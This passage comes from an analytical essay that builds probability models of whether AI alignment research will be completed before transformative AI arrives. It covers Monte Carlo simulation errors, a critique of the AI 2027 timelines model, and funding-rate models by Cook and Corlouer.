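This makes it possible to compare the model with direct guesses of the completion date, which don't use researcher-years. Apart Research made such a guess in its 2022 post *Safety timelines*. Fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. Very few of them had thought about when alignment would be solved, and their forecasts for that ended in 2037. The post optimistically took 2037 as the median, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared samples from that distribution with samples from a Metaculus forecast for AGI. Alignment was solved before AGI in 59% of cases.

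The ten-year standard deviation is almost exactly what the base case implies with σ = 1.8, but the median is more pessimistic. At 20% growth, a solution 15 years away requires in total about 15 times the effort already done, so the field would have been only 6% or 7% finished. A normal curve centred 15 years ahead with this standard deviation also puts 7% of its probability on dates before 2022, so the same conditioning problem arises here.

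The logarithmic form can also include uncertainty about how productive each researcher-year is. If productivity is log-normal and independent of R, the variance of its logarithm adds to σ². A standard deviation of 0.7 in log productivity would raise σ from 1.8 to only 1.93.

When the requirement and the deadline are both fixed, productivity can be the only unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, so the period may last at most 30 months.

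Without any safety research, the final AI system would exceed the ceiling by a factor of about 57, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety research. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if productivity is at least 0.57 (17.2 / 30) times the fitted value.

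Gan wants a guarantee, so he looks for a rule that works at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out. A probability distribution over productivity would turn his threshold into a completion probability. If the median is his fitted value, the probability that productivity exceeds 0.57 times that value is 79% with a log standard deviation of 0.7, and 62% with 1.8. These are upper limits, because the lab also needs computing power to develop its next systems. They are much higher than the base-case figures mainly because Gan assumes that a regulator can redirect a whole company's computing power to safety.

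A log-normal arrival date is often more realistic than a normal one. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses log-normals for both the date and the amount of research required. There is no closed form for that pair when effort grows exponentially, so it needs a table or a simulation. There is one if the headcount stays constant at h researchers. The remaining work then has to be at most hT, and the logarithms of both sides are normal:

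P = Φ( ln(h × median arrival time / median remaining work) / √(σ² + σ_T²) )

Here σ_T is the log standard deviation of the arrival date. With 1,820 researchers, a median wait of five years, a median of 60,000 researcher-years of work remaining, σ = 1.8 and σ_T = 1.2, the probability is 19%. If the arrival date were fixed at five years, it would be 15%.

### Why a wider timeline can help or hurt

Spreading the arrival date around a fixed median raised the completion probability in every case of the previous section, largely because it lengthened the average time until arrival. With the mean held fixed instead, the remaining effect is smaller and can raise or lower the probability.

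S(t) = F_R(E(t)) is the chance that the research is finished within t years. The completion probability is the average of S(t) over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. If S bends downward (each year adds less than the year before), an early arrival reduces the chance of finishing by more than an equally late one increases it. A wider spread of arrival dates around the same mean therefore lowers the average, whereas it raises the average if S bends upward. Both results follow from Jensen's inequality.

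With the Pareto requirement, S(t) = 1 − e^(−αgt), which is concave. Arrival in exactly five years gives 28%, and an exponential date with a mean of five years gives 25%. An exponential date with a median of five years gives 32%, because its mean is 7.2 years. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about whether uncertainty over the date raises or lowers the probability because one holds the mean fixed and the other the median.

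The next table compares a fixed date with an even chance of two dates that have the same average.

| Requirement | Exactly 5 years | 2 or 8 years | Exactly 15 years | 10 or 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 0.7 | 2% | 10% | 89% | 71% |
| Log-normal over remaining work, σ = 1.8 | 22% | 22% | 69% | 66% |
| Log-uniform, 10,000 to 490,000 | 23% | 23% | 70% | 70% |
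| Pareto, α = 0.36 | 28% | 26% | 62% | 60% |

With the narrow log-normal, spread in the arrival time can raise or lower the probability, because the curve bends upward until about 10.3 years and downward after that. Spread around five years raises it. There is almost no chance of finishing the research by then, so arrival at eight years adds much more to the probability than arrival at two years can subtract. Spread around 15 years lowers it, because the research is probably done by then and an early arrival reduces the probability more than a late one increases it. The wide log-normal's curve starts bending downward at about 6.3 years, but it is so nearly straight that spread hardly matters.

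For small spreads, a quick estimate is

P ≈ S(m) + ½ S″(m) s²

where m is the mean arrival time, s is its standard deviation and S″ is the second derivative of the curve. For the Pareto and an exponential date this gives 24%, close to the exact 25%, even though a standard deviation of five years is hardly small.

To find where the sign changes, let k(t) be the hazard rate of completion, the chance per year that researchers finish now if they haven't already. Then S′ = k(1 − S), and differentiating again gives

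S″ = (1 − S)(k′ − k²)

Spread helps when k, the yearly chance of completion, rises at a rate greater than k². Under the Pareto with steady growth, k stays at αg, so spread always hurts. Under the log-uniform, k rises at exactly k², so the curve is straight and spread has no effect. In the base case, this takes k from 4.7% a year to 6.1% after five years.

Accelerating effort can therefore reverse the result. For the Pareto, the curve bends upward if the growth rate g increases by more than αg² a year, which is about 1.2 percentage points here. AI help that raised g from 0.18 to 0.41 over five years (from 20% to 50% annual growth) would exceed that, at about 4.5 points a year. For the log-uniform, any acceleration is enough. The 25% for the Pareto race assumes steady growth, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about the date must be bad for alignment.

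### Which input matters most

The sensitivity table changes one input at a time. It uses the wide log-normal over remaining work, first with arrival in exactly five years and then with the five-date timeline from the hand calculation. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the ranges for past effort and the share of the work done, as well as the 50% growth rate. The latest arrival date is the upper end of the paper's 5-to-20-year range. Changing the median of the five-date timeline scales all its dates by the same factor.

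| Input | Range | Completion probability, fixed date | Completion probability, five dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | 22% | 26% |
| Median arrival time | 1.5 to 20 years | 5% to 85% | 7% to 64% |
| Past effort, with the requirement kept at 70,000 | 3,600 to 27,000 | 8% to 49% | 14% to 45% |
| Past effort, with the requirement kept at seven times past effort | 3,600 to 27,000 | 22% | 26% |
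| AI multiplier in the final year | 1 to 10 | 22% to 47% | 26% to 48% |
| Yearly growth in headcount | 0% to 50% | 15% to 35% | 15% to 37% |
| Spread of the requirement, σ | 0.85 to 2.0 | 5% to 24% | 20% to 27% |
| Share of the work already done | 10% to 20% | 16% to 29% | 21% to 31% |

The arrival date has the largest effect in both columns, partly because forecasters disagree about it so much. At 20% growth, doubling the required effort has the same effect on the total log-normal formula as bringing transformative AI forward by ln 2 / g, or 3.8 years. The two estimates of the share done differ by a factor of two, which is equivalent to that shift, while the arrival dates in the table are 18.5 years apart.

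How much past effort matters depends on how the total work required is estimated. The base case derives the total from the share already done, so the count of past work cancels out, and the sevenfold disagreement between the language models' counts doesn't affect the probability. If the total of 70,000 came from historical comparisons instead, past effort would be the second most important input, because a larger count would mean that the field is both further along and adding work faster.

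A tenfold multiplier in the final year gives a probability of 38% instead of 47% for the fixed date with the median of 100,000, which is safer to use when effort includes AI labour. The overall multiplier of 2.7, which seemed easier to defend, gives 29% with the original median.

Assuming a fixed arrival date can exaggerate the effect of σ, the spread of the requirement. If arrival is exactly five years away, changing σ from 0.85 to 2.0 multiplies the probability by almost five. With the five-date timeline, the same change adds only seven percentage points, because a wide spread raises the probability for early dates and lowers it for late ones. Someone who is very unsure of the date can therefore worry less about σ than someone who is confident that it is five years away.

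A forecaster can also compare the two sources of variance to see which quantity would be more useful to know. In the log-normal formula, the requirement contributes σ² to the variance and the date contributes g²s². The date contributes more if s exceeds σ/g, which is 9.9 years when σ is 1.8 and 4.7 years when σ is 0.85. The five-date timeline has a standard deviation of 5.7 years, so learning how hard alignment is would be more useful under the wide log-normal, and learning the date would be more useful under the narrow one. Faster growth in effort lowers the threshold because each year of delay then adds more research.

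Which of the remaining inputs matters most depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in two years, headcount growth makes little difference, and the chance of finishing the research in time is 6% with no growth and 9% with 50% growth. The low end of the requirement matters more, since raising σ from 0.85 to 2.0 raises the chance from 0.1% to 10%. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, the same change in σ raises the chance only from 43% to 47%, but headcount growth raises it from 25% to 79%.

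## Running the model as a simulation, and how it goes wrong

The formulas and tables so far mostly handle two uncertain inputs, the required effort and the arrival date. A forecaster who is also unsure about the growth rate, the help from AI and the lead time has to average over all five, which is impractical by hand. A Monte Carlo simulation is easier. A computer draws a random value for each input, checks whether the research finishes in time, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the research finishes in time is an estimate of the completion probability.

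### The procedure

In outline, the program is:

```
successes = 0
repeat N times:
    R = random required effort, given that R > E(0)
    g = random yearly growth rate
    T = random arrival time, given that T > 0
    E = E(0) × (1 + g)^T
    if R ≤ E, add 1 to successes
completion probability = successes / N
```

To draw from the log-uniform requirement, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets R = 10,000 × 49^u. For an exponential arrival date with a median of five years, it picks a second number v and sets T = −5 × log₂(1 − v). Suppose that u is 0.15, v is 0.3 and growth stays at 20%. Then R is 17,900 researcher-years and transformative AI arrives after 2.6 years, when researchers have done only 16,000, so the run counts as a failure. Over many runs, the share of successes settles at 32%, which matches the formula. A forecaster should reproduce a known answer like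 this before adding anything else to the model.

The sampling error is √(P(1 − P) / N). If P is 20%, 10,000 draws give an error of 0.4 percentage points, and a million draws reduce it to 0.04. Most computers can do either in seconds.

The number of draws matters more when the probability is tiny. Under the narrow log-normal (σ = 0.7), the chance of finishing within a year is below 0.0001%, so 10,000 draws will almost certainly contain no successes. From N draws with no successes, we can conclude only that the probability is probably below 3/N, which is 0.03% for 10,000 draws.

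Sampling error also matters when a forecaster compares two similar scenarios. Raising growth from 20% to 21% adds 1.1 percentage points to the base-case probability with a log-uniform requirement. If the two scenarios use separate sets of 10,000 draws, the difference between them has a sampling error of 0.6 points. Using the same random numbers in both reduces that error to 0.1 points.

Running more draws does not make the inputs more accurate. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that such a simulation only works out what follows from its assumptions. The 0.4 points measure only the error from stopping at 10,000 draws. Switching from the narrow log-normal to the wide one (σ = 1.8) changes the five-year answer from 2% to 22%, and more draws would not show which distribution is right.

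### Errors in the draws

The required effort is unknown but fixed, so each run should use a single value of R. A common mistake is to step through the years and draw a new R in each one. With the log-uniform requirement and arrival in five years, each new draw succeeds with a probability of 4.7% in the first year, 9.4% in the second and so on, up to 23.4% in the fifth. The chance of at least one success is then

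1 − (0.953 × 0.906 × 0.859 × 0.813 × 0.766) = 54%

The correct answer is 23%. With this error, the answer depends on the length of the step. Half-yearly steps give 76%, and monthly steps give over 99.9%. Halving the step is therefore a good test, since the answer should stay almost the same if the simulation is correct.

Redrawing the growth rate every year has the opposite effect and makes the result look too certain. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the continuous growth rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After five years, the logarithm of total effort has a standard deviation of 0.5 if each run uses one growth rate, but only 0.22 if the rate is redrawn every year, because good and bad years partly cancel. Yearly draws are appropriate for real fluctuations in hiring, but not for uncertainty about the trend.

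Forgetting to condition on non-completion is easy to detect by setting the arrival time to zero. The share of successes should then be zero, unless the forecaster has deliberately allowed for existing methods being good enough. Without the conditioning, the log-normal over total effort (median 70,000, σ = 1.8) gives 14% at zero years and 28% instead of 17% at five years.

The fix is to discard every run in which R is below 10,000. Raising those values of R to 10,000 doesn't work, because the runs then count as very easy successes and the answer stays at 28%. If R and T are correlated, the program has to discard both values and draw a new pair, because keeping the old T would match it with an R it wasn't drawn with.

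Misread parameters can distort the result more than any of these errors. Some software asks for the mean of a log-normal quantity, and some for the mean of its logarithm. If a forecaster enters the median remaining work of 60,000 researcher-years as the mean, with σ = 1.8, the median becomes about 11,900 and the chance of finishing in five years rises from 22% to 55%. In base-10 logarithms the same σ is 0.78, and entering that value where the software expects natural logarithms lowers the chance from 22% to 4%. Printing the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the draws and comparing them with the original estimate catches both mistakes. For the wide log-normal they should be about 3,100, 60,000 and 1.2 million.

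Adding the medians of the parts also doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose the remaining work consists of two independent parts, each log-normal with a median of 30,000 and a σ of 1.8. The larger of the two draws in each run has a median of about 80,000, so the median of the total must be higher than that, whereas adding the two medians gives only 60,000.

Another error is to let some arrival dates fall in the past. A normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of five years places 16% of its draws before today. Effort was below 10,000 then, so all of these runs fail. With the log-uniform requirement, the estimated probability of success is 25%. Discarding the impossible dates raises it to 30%, but also moves the median arrival time from five years to six. A forecaster who meant a median of five years from today should use a distribution that can't produce negative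 values, such as a log-normal. A negative value for the smallest T in the sample reveals the error.

A spreadsheet that ends too soon leaves out late arrival dates. If the arrival date is exponentially distributed with a median of five years, 12.5% of arrivals come after year 15. The answer for the log-uniform requirement then depends on how the simulation handles those arrivals.

| Treatment of arrivals after 15 years | Completion probability |
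|---|---|
| Kept at their own dates | 32% |
| Moved to year 15 | 30% |
| Discarded | 24% |
| Counted as failures | 21% |

Transformative AI arrives late in only a few runs, but research is most likely to finish in those runs. If doubling the length of the simulation changes the estimated probability, the original simulation was too short.

The last of these errors is reporting the mean of R. With the Pareto requirement (α = 0.36), the mean is infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. A simulation still produces an average, because any finite sample has one, but that average keeps growing with the number of draws. It is typically over 100 million researcher-years with 100 draws and over 400 billion with 10,000. The median stays near 70,000. The completion probability also stays near 28%, because it depends only on the fraction of runs that succeed.

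The effort done by arrival can also have an infinite mean. If arrival time is exponential with a median of five years and effort grows 20% a year, total effort at arrival follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.76. Its median is 24,900 researcher-years, but rare, extremely late arrivals make its mean infinite. Comparing mean effort with mean requirement would then involve comparing two infinities. Even for the wide log-normal, whose mean is finite, the mean remaining work is about 300,000 researcher-years, five times the median.

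### Why comparing medians misleads

Problems like these might suggest avoiding means altogether. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertain probabilities span several orders of magnitude. Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but puts more emphasis on the whole distribution of possible risks.

The distribution is worth showing, but the overall probability of completion is the mean of the conditional probabilities. In the earlier mixture that gave one fifth of the weight to the expert panel's timeline, the mean is a 25% chance of finishing, while the weighted median of the two probabilities is 10%.

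*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, illustrates the same problem with real disagreement. It uses several reviewers' estimates of the steps in Carlsmith's argument that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The median reviewer's estimates implied a risk of about 9%. A curve fitted to the spread of opinion suggested that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. Reporting that the median outcome is survival would leave out the part of the distribution that people are worried about.

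Bates, who posts online as Froolow and has taught modelling in health economics, also simulated a race between alignment and catastrophe. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe happens only if every one of a series of uncertain steps goes badly. The steps have no dates, so the argument can't represent alignment being solved partway through and preventing the catastrophe. Bates added a time to each step and simulated three processes, with the outcome determined by whichever finished first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule.

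The dates came from Bates's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. When Bates drew dates from the answers thousands of times, alignment came first in a fair share of runs even though its median was a few years later, and the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates kept the probabilities of the individual steps at their averages, so that only the timing could change the result.

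In the survey, about 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe, but the figure was 65% among those who thought alignment possible within a century. Many of the others gave no date for alignment, which Bates took to mean that they thought it would never be possible.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how Bates set up the race. The deadline is the catastrophe, which may come years after AI is invented, and only one respondent expected alignment before the invention. With the deadline used for T in the base case, the fall would probably be much smaller. Bates also defines alignment as a single step that removes the risk completely, and makes it depend only on time, not on how much research people do. Part of the lost 3.1 points went to other disasters rather than to good outcomes. The simulation also assumes that AI arrives before 2070, although the survey question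 about catastrophe did not. I therefore trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The median dates alone don't determine the probability that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives. Suppose the two dates are independent and normally distributed, with medians of 2060 for alignment and mid-2055 for transformative AI, and standard deviations of 15 years. Alignment then comes first 42% of the time. With lopsided distributions, the process with the later median can even be more likely to finish first. Suppose alignment takes 2 years with a probability of 49% and 12 years otherwise, so its median is 12. Transformative AI takes 20 years with a probability of 49% and 10 years otherwise, so its median is 10. If the two times are independent, alignment finishes first with a probability of 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.49, or 74%.

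A simulation built on a survey should take the date transformative AI arrives and the date enough alignment research is done from the same respondent. Someone who expects AI to progress quickly may expect the same of alignment research, and pairing dates from different respondents would lose that correlation.

### When the inputs depend on one another

The pseudocode draws R and T separately, which is correct only if they are independent. Suppose instead that a harder alignment problem tends to come with a later arrival, perhaps because the same technical obstacles slow both. If the requirement is log-normal, the arrival date is normal and ρ is the correlation between ln R and T, the formula from the previous section becomes

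P = Φ( (gm − ln(M / E(0))) / √(σ² + g²s² − 2ρσgs) )

To simulate this, the computer draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. It uses z₁ for the logarithm of R and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂ for the arrival date.

With σ = 1.8, a mean arrival time of five years and a standard deviation of two years, the probability is 28.7% when the inputs are independent. It falls to 26.5% with a correlation of +0.5 and rises to 30.3% with −0.5. These are the figures before conditioning on non-completion.

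In the base case, a positive correlation between the problem's difficulty and the wait for transformative AI lowers the probability that research finishes in time, even though it gives researchers more time for harder problems. Research usually falls short in this case, and it succeeds mainly when the problem is easy or the wait is long. A positive correlation makes an easy problem and a long wait less likely to occur together. If the mean wait were longer than 10.7 years, research would usually finish, and a positive correlation would raise the probability.

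Correlation between the arrival date and the requirement has little effect because the arrival date adds much less spread. A standard deviation of two years in the arrival date changes the logarithm of effort by only 0.36, while the logarithm of the requirement has a standard deviation of 1.8. Even a perfect correlation would move the probability only to 24% if positive, or 32% if negative.

Correlation has a proportionally larger effect when the spreads of the arrival time and the research required are closer. Suppose headcount is constant at 1,820 and the arrival time is log-normal, with a median of five years and σ_T = 1.2. If the research required has σ = 1.8, the probability is 19% when the two are independent. A correlation of +0.5 between their logarithms lowers it to 12%, and −0.5 raises it to 24%. With σ = 0.85, the independent answer is 10%, and the same correlations give 4% and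 15%.

AI labour creates a different dependence, because it can speed up both alignment research and the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to take three years or seven, and AI is equally likely to multiply alignment work by ten in the final year or not help at all. If the program draws the two independently, the narrow log-normal gives a 24% chance of finishing. A quarter of the runs then combine a seven-year wait with strong AI help, and two thirds of those succeed. If strong help always comes with the three-year arrival, that combination disappears and the chance falls to 16%. With the wide log-normal, the difference is less than half a percentage point, so the dependence matters most if you are fairly confident about the size of the problem.

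For this reason, simulating the common cause is usually better than guessing a correlation. A program can first draw the pace of AI progress, then use it to set both the arrival date and the productivity of researchers. According to PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' reference site, a modeller who does use correlations is responsible for assigning and justifying each value.

Trying several correlations still doesn't cover every way two quantities can depend on each other. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) multiplies two log-normal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asks how often the product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, the probability is 6.5%. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, it could be anything from 0% to 25%, and even infinitely many draws would not determine it. Knowing that the correlation is zero would not determine it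 either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated in infinitely many ways, only one of which is independence.

The completion probability has the same kind of bound. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the required effort and G that of the effort done by arrival. However the two quantities depend on each other, the completion probability is at least the largest value of F(x) − G(x), and at most one minus the largest value of G(x) − F(x). In the case above, where correlations could only produce answers between 24% and 32%, these limits are 14% and 45%. Reaching either limit would take a strange form of dependence. For 45%, transformative AI would have to come late in exactly the cases where a little more time is enough. The limits show how much the 28.7% depends on assuming independence, but they are not a realistic range of forecasts.

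Ferson treats probabilities as frequencies, and on that view assuming independence requires data. The completion probability is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because alignment will be solved at most once. A forecaster may reasonably believe that two inputs are nearly independent, but should state that belief, because the software will treat the inputs as independent even if the forecaster says nothing.

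Ferson also describes an error analysts can make when working backwards from a result. If C is the product of A and B, drawing C and A independently and dividing does not recover the distribution of B, because C depends on A. A similar error is possible in the base case, which derives the requirement R from past effort E(0) and the share of the work done s, so R has to equal E(0)/s in every run.

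Suppose past effort, E(0), has a 90% range of 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, and the total requirement, R, is log-normal with σ = 0.85. If the program calculates R from E(0), the uncertainty in E(0) cancels out and the chance of finishing in five years is 11%. Drawing R and E(0) separately gives 16%, because some of those runs pair a low R with a high E(0) that should have raised it.

### Errors in the structure of the model

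A model can pass all these checks and still use the wrong formula. The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, is a well-documented example. It simulated the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

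A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym examined the code in June 2025. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explains, the model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

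Task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user lowered the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by arguing that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no upper limit on this measure, so the trend must eventually become steeper than an exponential. The forecasters add that anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling time, since they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, and it also means that changing either input alone gives a meaningless result.

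Past data isn't enough to choose between the curves. In the critique, two curves with three parameters each fit the same measurements about equally well. By 2030, one predicts an infinite task length and the other a length of a few months. titotal also presents six curves, without endorsing any of them, that arguably fit the data if one accepts reasons for ignoring some points. Their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never.

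Running the model backwards revealed a bug. The code assumed that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, but it implied a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down. The AI Futures Project traced this to the way the code interpolated between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. The code should have interpolated between the gains of 0.1 and 7.5 and then added one, which gives 1.87.

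Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. This fix, the other corrections that titotal and a second critic prompted, and a few of the forecasters' own together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Delaying the average arrival date by 27 months would add 10.5 percentage points to the completion probability under the log-uniform requirement, more than 25 times the sampling error from 10,000 draws.

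The AI Futures Project and its critic titotal still disagree about whether such a model is worth using. According to titotal, a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with past data before people base decisions on it. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make decisions that depend on timelines anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes much the same argument, but warns that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

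Later changes partly support both sides. The AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025, and the new version put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before then. The critique had identified this weakness, since removing AI's effect on research from one version moved its median by four years.

New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update shortened its timelines slightly further. The original date may turn out to be nearly right, but that would not show that the original code was correct, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

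Two of these tests are just as useful for the completion model. One is to give an input an absurd value. If the median remaining work rises a thousandfold, to 60 million researcher-years, the chance of finishing in five years should be almost zero. A model of AI labour could fail this test over longer periods. Total effort in the base case takes 3.8 years to double. If each doubling took 25% less time than the last, effort would become infinite after 15.2 years, and the model would count any later arrival of transformative AI as a success, however hard alignment was.

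The other is to project effort backwards. At 20% growth a year, 1,820 researchers today would mean about 880 in 2022. McAleese's count for that year was 400, or about 660 after converting it to the broader count the base case uses. Growth from 660 to 1,820 in four years is 29% a year. Part of the gap is probably due to organisations his earlier count missed. If headcount really has been growing by 29% a year and continues to, total effort in five years will be about 28,400 researcher-years instead of 24,900, and the chance of finishing under the log-uniform requirement will be 27% instead of 23%.

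## Replacing the single threshold with partial success

The threshold model assigns no value to research that falls short of the required effort R, or to additional research beyond R. Leike's objection to all-or-nothing success and Dearnaley's layers of precautions both suggest a more gradual model.

Some risk forecasts are gradual too. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most effort and political support, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In his Plan D, which lies between these extremes, a small team inside an AI company works with limited computing power and little support from the rest of the company. The plans differ in political support as well as in research, so the estimates don't show the effect of research alone.

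One way to give credit for unfinished work is to choose a function g(x), the share of the avoidable risk that research removes when a fraction x of the required work is done. The expected share of avoidable risk removed is then the average of g(E/R) over the possible values of R.

In the invented distribution from the first section, R is equally likely to be 20,000, 40,000, 70,000, 120,000 or 250,000 researcher-years. With 24,900 researcher-years done, the field has completed 100%, 62%, 36%, 21% or 10% of the required work. If risk falls in proportion to the work done, research removes 46% of the avoidable risk on average. If early work is worth less, so that g(x) is x², the average is 31%. Under the threshold model, the average is 20%.

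With Greenblatt's 75% and 7% as the extremes, these figures imply a takeover risk of 44%, 54% and 61% respectively. Proportional credit is probably too generous, because a method that controls an AI in half of all situations may prevent much less than half of the danger.

The value of research beyond R depends on the definition of "solved". Under McAleese's standard, a risk of about 1 in 1,000, little risk remains for further research to remove. Dearnaley's standard only requires getting past most of the extreme risk, so further research could still remove a good deal.

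### A chance of success that rises with preparation

Cook and Corlouer replaced the threshold with a smooth curve in 2022. They wanted to know how fast funders should spend on AI risk, so they imagined a single funder who controls the whole budget and invests whatever is left each year. The funder builds up two stocks. One is research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models ready for use. The other is influence over how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy.

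If K is the stock of research and x is yearly spending on it, then

dK/dt = x^η K^α − λK

They set η at 0.3, so doubling the spending produces new research only 23% faster. They set α at zero, so existing research doesn't change the cost of new research, and λ, the rate at which research loses its relevance, at 3% a year. Influence follows a similar equation, but half of it disappears in about 2.8 years and competition makes it more expensive. They guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% of the influence it had bought in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2%.

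The two stocks combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here I is influence, γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. At their value of ρ = 0.3, with equal weights and equal stocks, doubling research alone raises preparedness by 44%. If neither stock could replace the other, doubling research alone would not raise preparedness at all, because developers would not adopt the extra research. The threshold model has no influence term and accounts for adoption only through the lead time.

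The chance of success if AGI arrives at preparedness S is

Q(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))

This is the logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest at S₀, where the chance is 50%, and slowly again near the top. A larger l makes it steeper. (The technical description on their page gives only the denominator, but their simplified version has the full formula.) They average Q over arrival dates, applying the discount for other catastrophes described earlier.

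The table gives their three settings. The fourth column follows from the formula and is in their rough units of quality-adjusted effort. The last column shows the average share of capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030 if the median AGI date is 2030, 2040 or 2050.

| Setting | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra preparedness for a 50% chance | Best yearly spending (2030 / 2040 / 2050) |
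|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 25% / 18% / 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 30% / 12% / 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 35% / 8% / 5% |

For the hard problem, spending should be fastest if AGI is near and slowest if it is far away. Because the curve is S-shaped, a funder who can't yet afford to reach its steep middle may do better to save until they can.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders were spending too slowly, at no more than 3% of their capital a year. Compared with spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence, the best spending schedule raised the chance of success, in relative terms, by 39% in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by under 2% in the hard case with AGI around 2050. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, the discounted chance of success was about 32%. It fell to 9% with a tenth of the money and rose to 67% with ten times as much.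 A six-month warning, during which funders could spend a tenth of their money, raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms.

In November 2022 they added a Monte Carlo simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random. In this simulation, the best fixed rate of spending was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. They called these results preliminary because the simulation used few samples.

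The spending advice is now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the $32 billion counted as the wider movement's money was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when his exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. The model also has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more".

The S-curve only partly answers the objection to a single threshold, because the chance of success now rises gradually but each outcome is still either a success or a failure. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this and suggest that an extension could give intermediate outcomes and near misses their own values.

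### Why the S-curve and the threshold give the same number

Any curve that never falls and runs from 0 to 1 is the cumulative distribution function of some unknown quantity (apart from a technicality about jumps). Q(S) can therefore be read either as the chance of success at a known level of preparedness S, or as the chance that the unknown level required for success is no higher than S.

The two readings give the same result in every run of a simulation. Under the S-curve reading, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and counts a success if u ≤ Q(S). Under the threshold reading, it converts the same u into a required level, Q⁻¹(u), and counts a success if that level is at most S. These two conditions are equivalent. For the logistic curve, the required level has a median of S₀ and a standard deviation of π/(l√3), or about 1.8/l.

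In the base case, let S be the natural logarithm of total effort E, with l = 1 and the midpoint at 70,000 researcher-years. The curve simplifies to

Q = E / (E + 70,000)

At 24,900 researcher-years this gives 26%. The implied requirement has a log standard deviation of 1.8, the same as the wide log-normal. That log-normal gave 28% before conditioning on non-completion.

If success is certain in some cases and impossible in others, regardless of preparation, the curve runs between a floor above 0 and a ceiling below 1. Cook and Corlouer advise users to describe only the cases that preparation can affect, because stretching or shifting the curve doesn't change the best spending schedule. It does change the probability of success, so a forecaster has to add the other cases back. Their probabilities are p₀ and p∞ in the section on required effort.

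New evidence affects the two readings differently. Under the S-curve above, the chance of success with today's 10,000 researcher-years is 12.5%. If that is the chance that the field has already done enough, and researchers would have noticed, we can rule that possibility out because they haven't finished. The five-year probability then falls from 26% to 16%. If 12.5% is instead the chance that things would go well if transformative AI arrived today, nothing has tested it yet, so the five-year probability stays at 26%.

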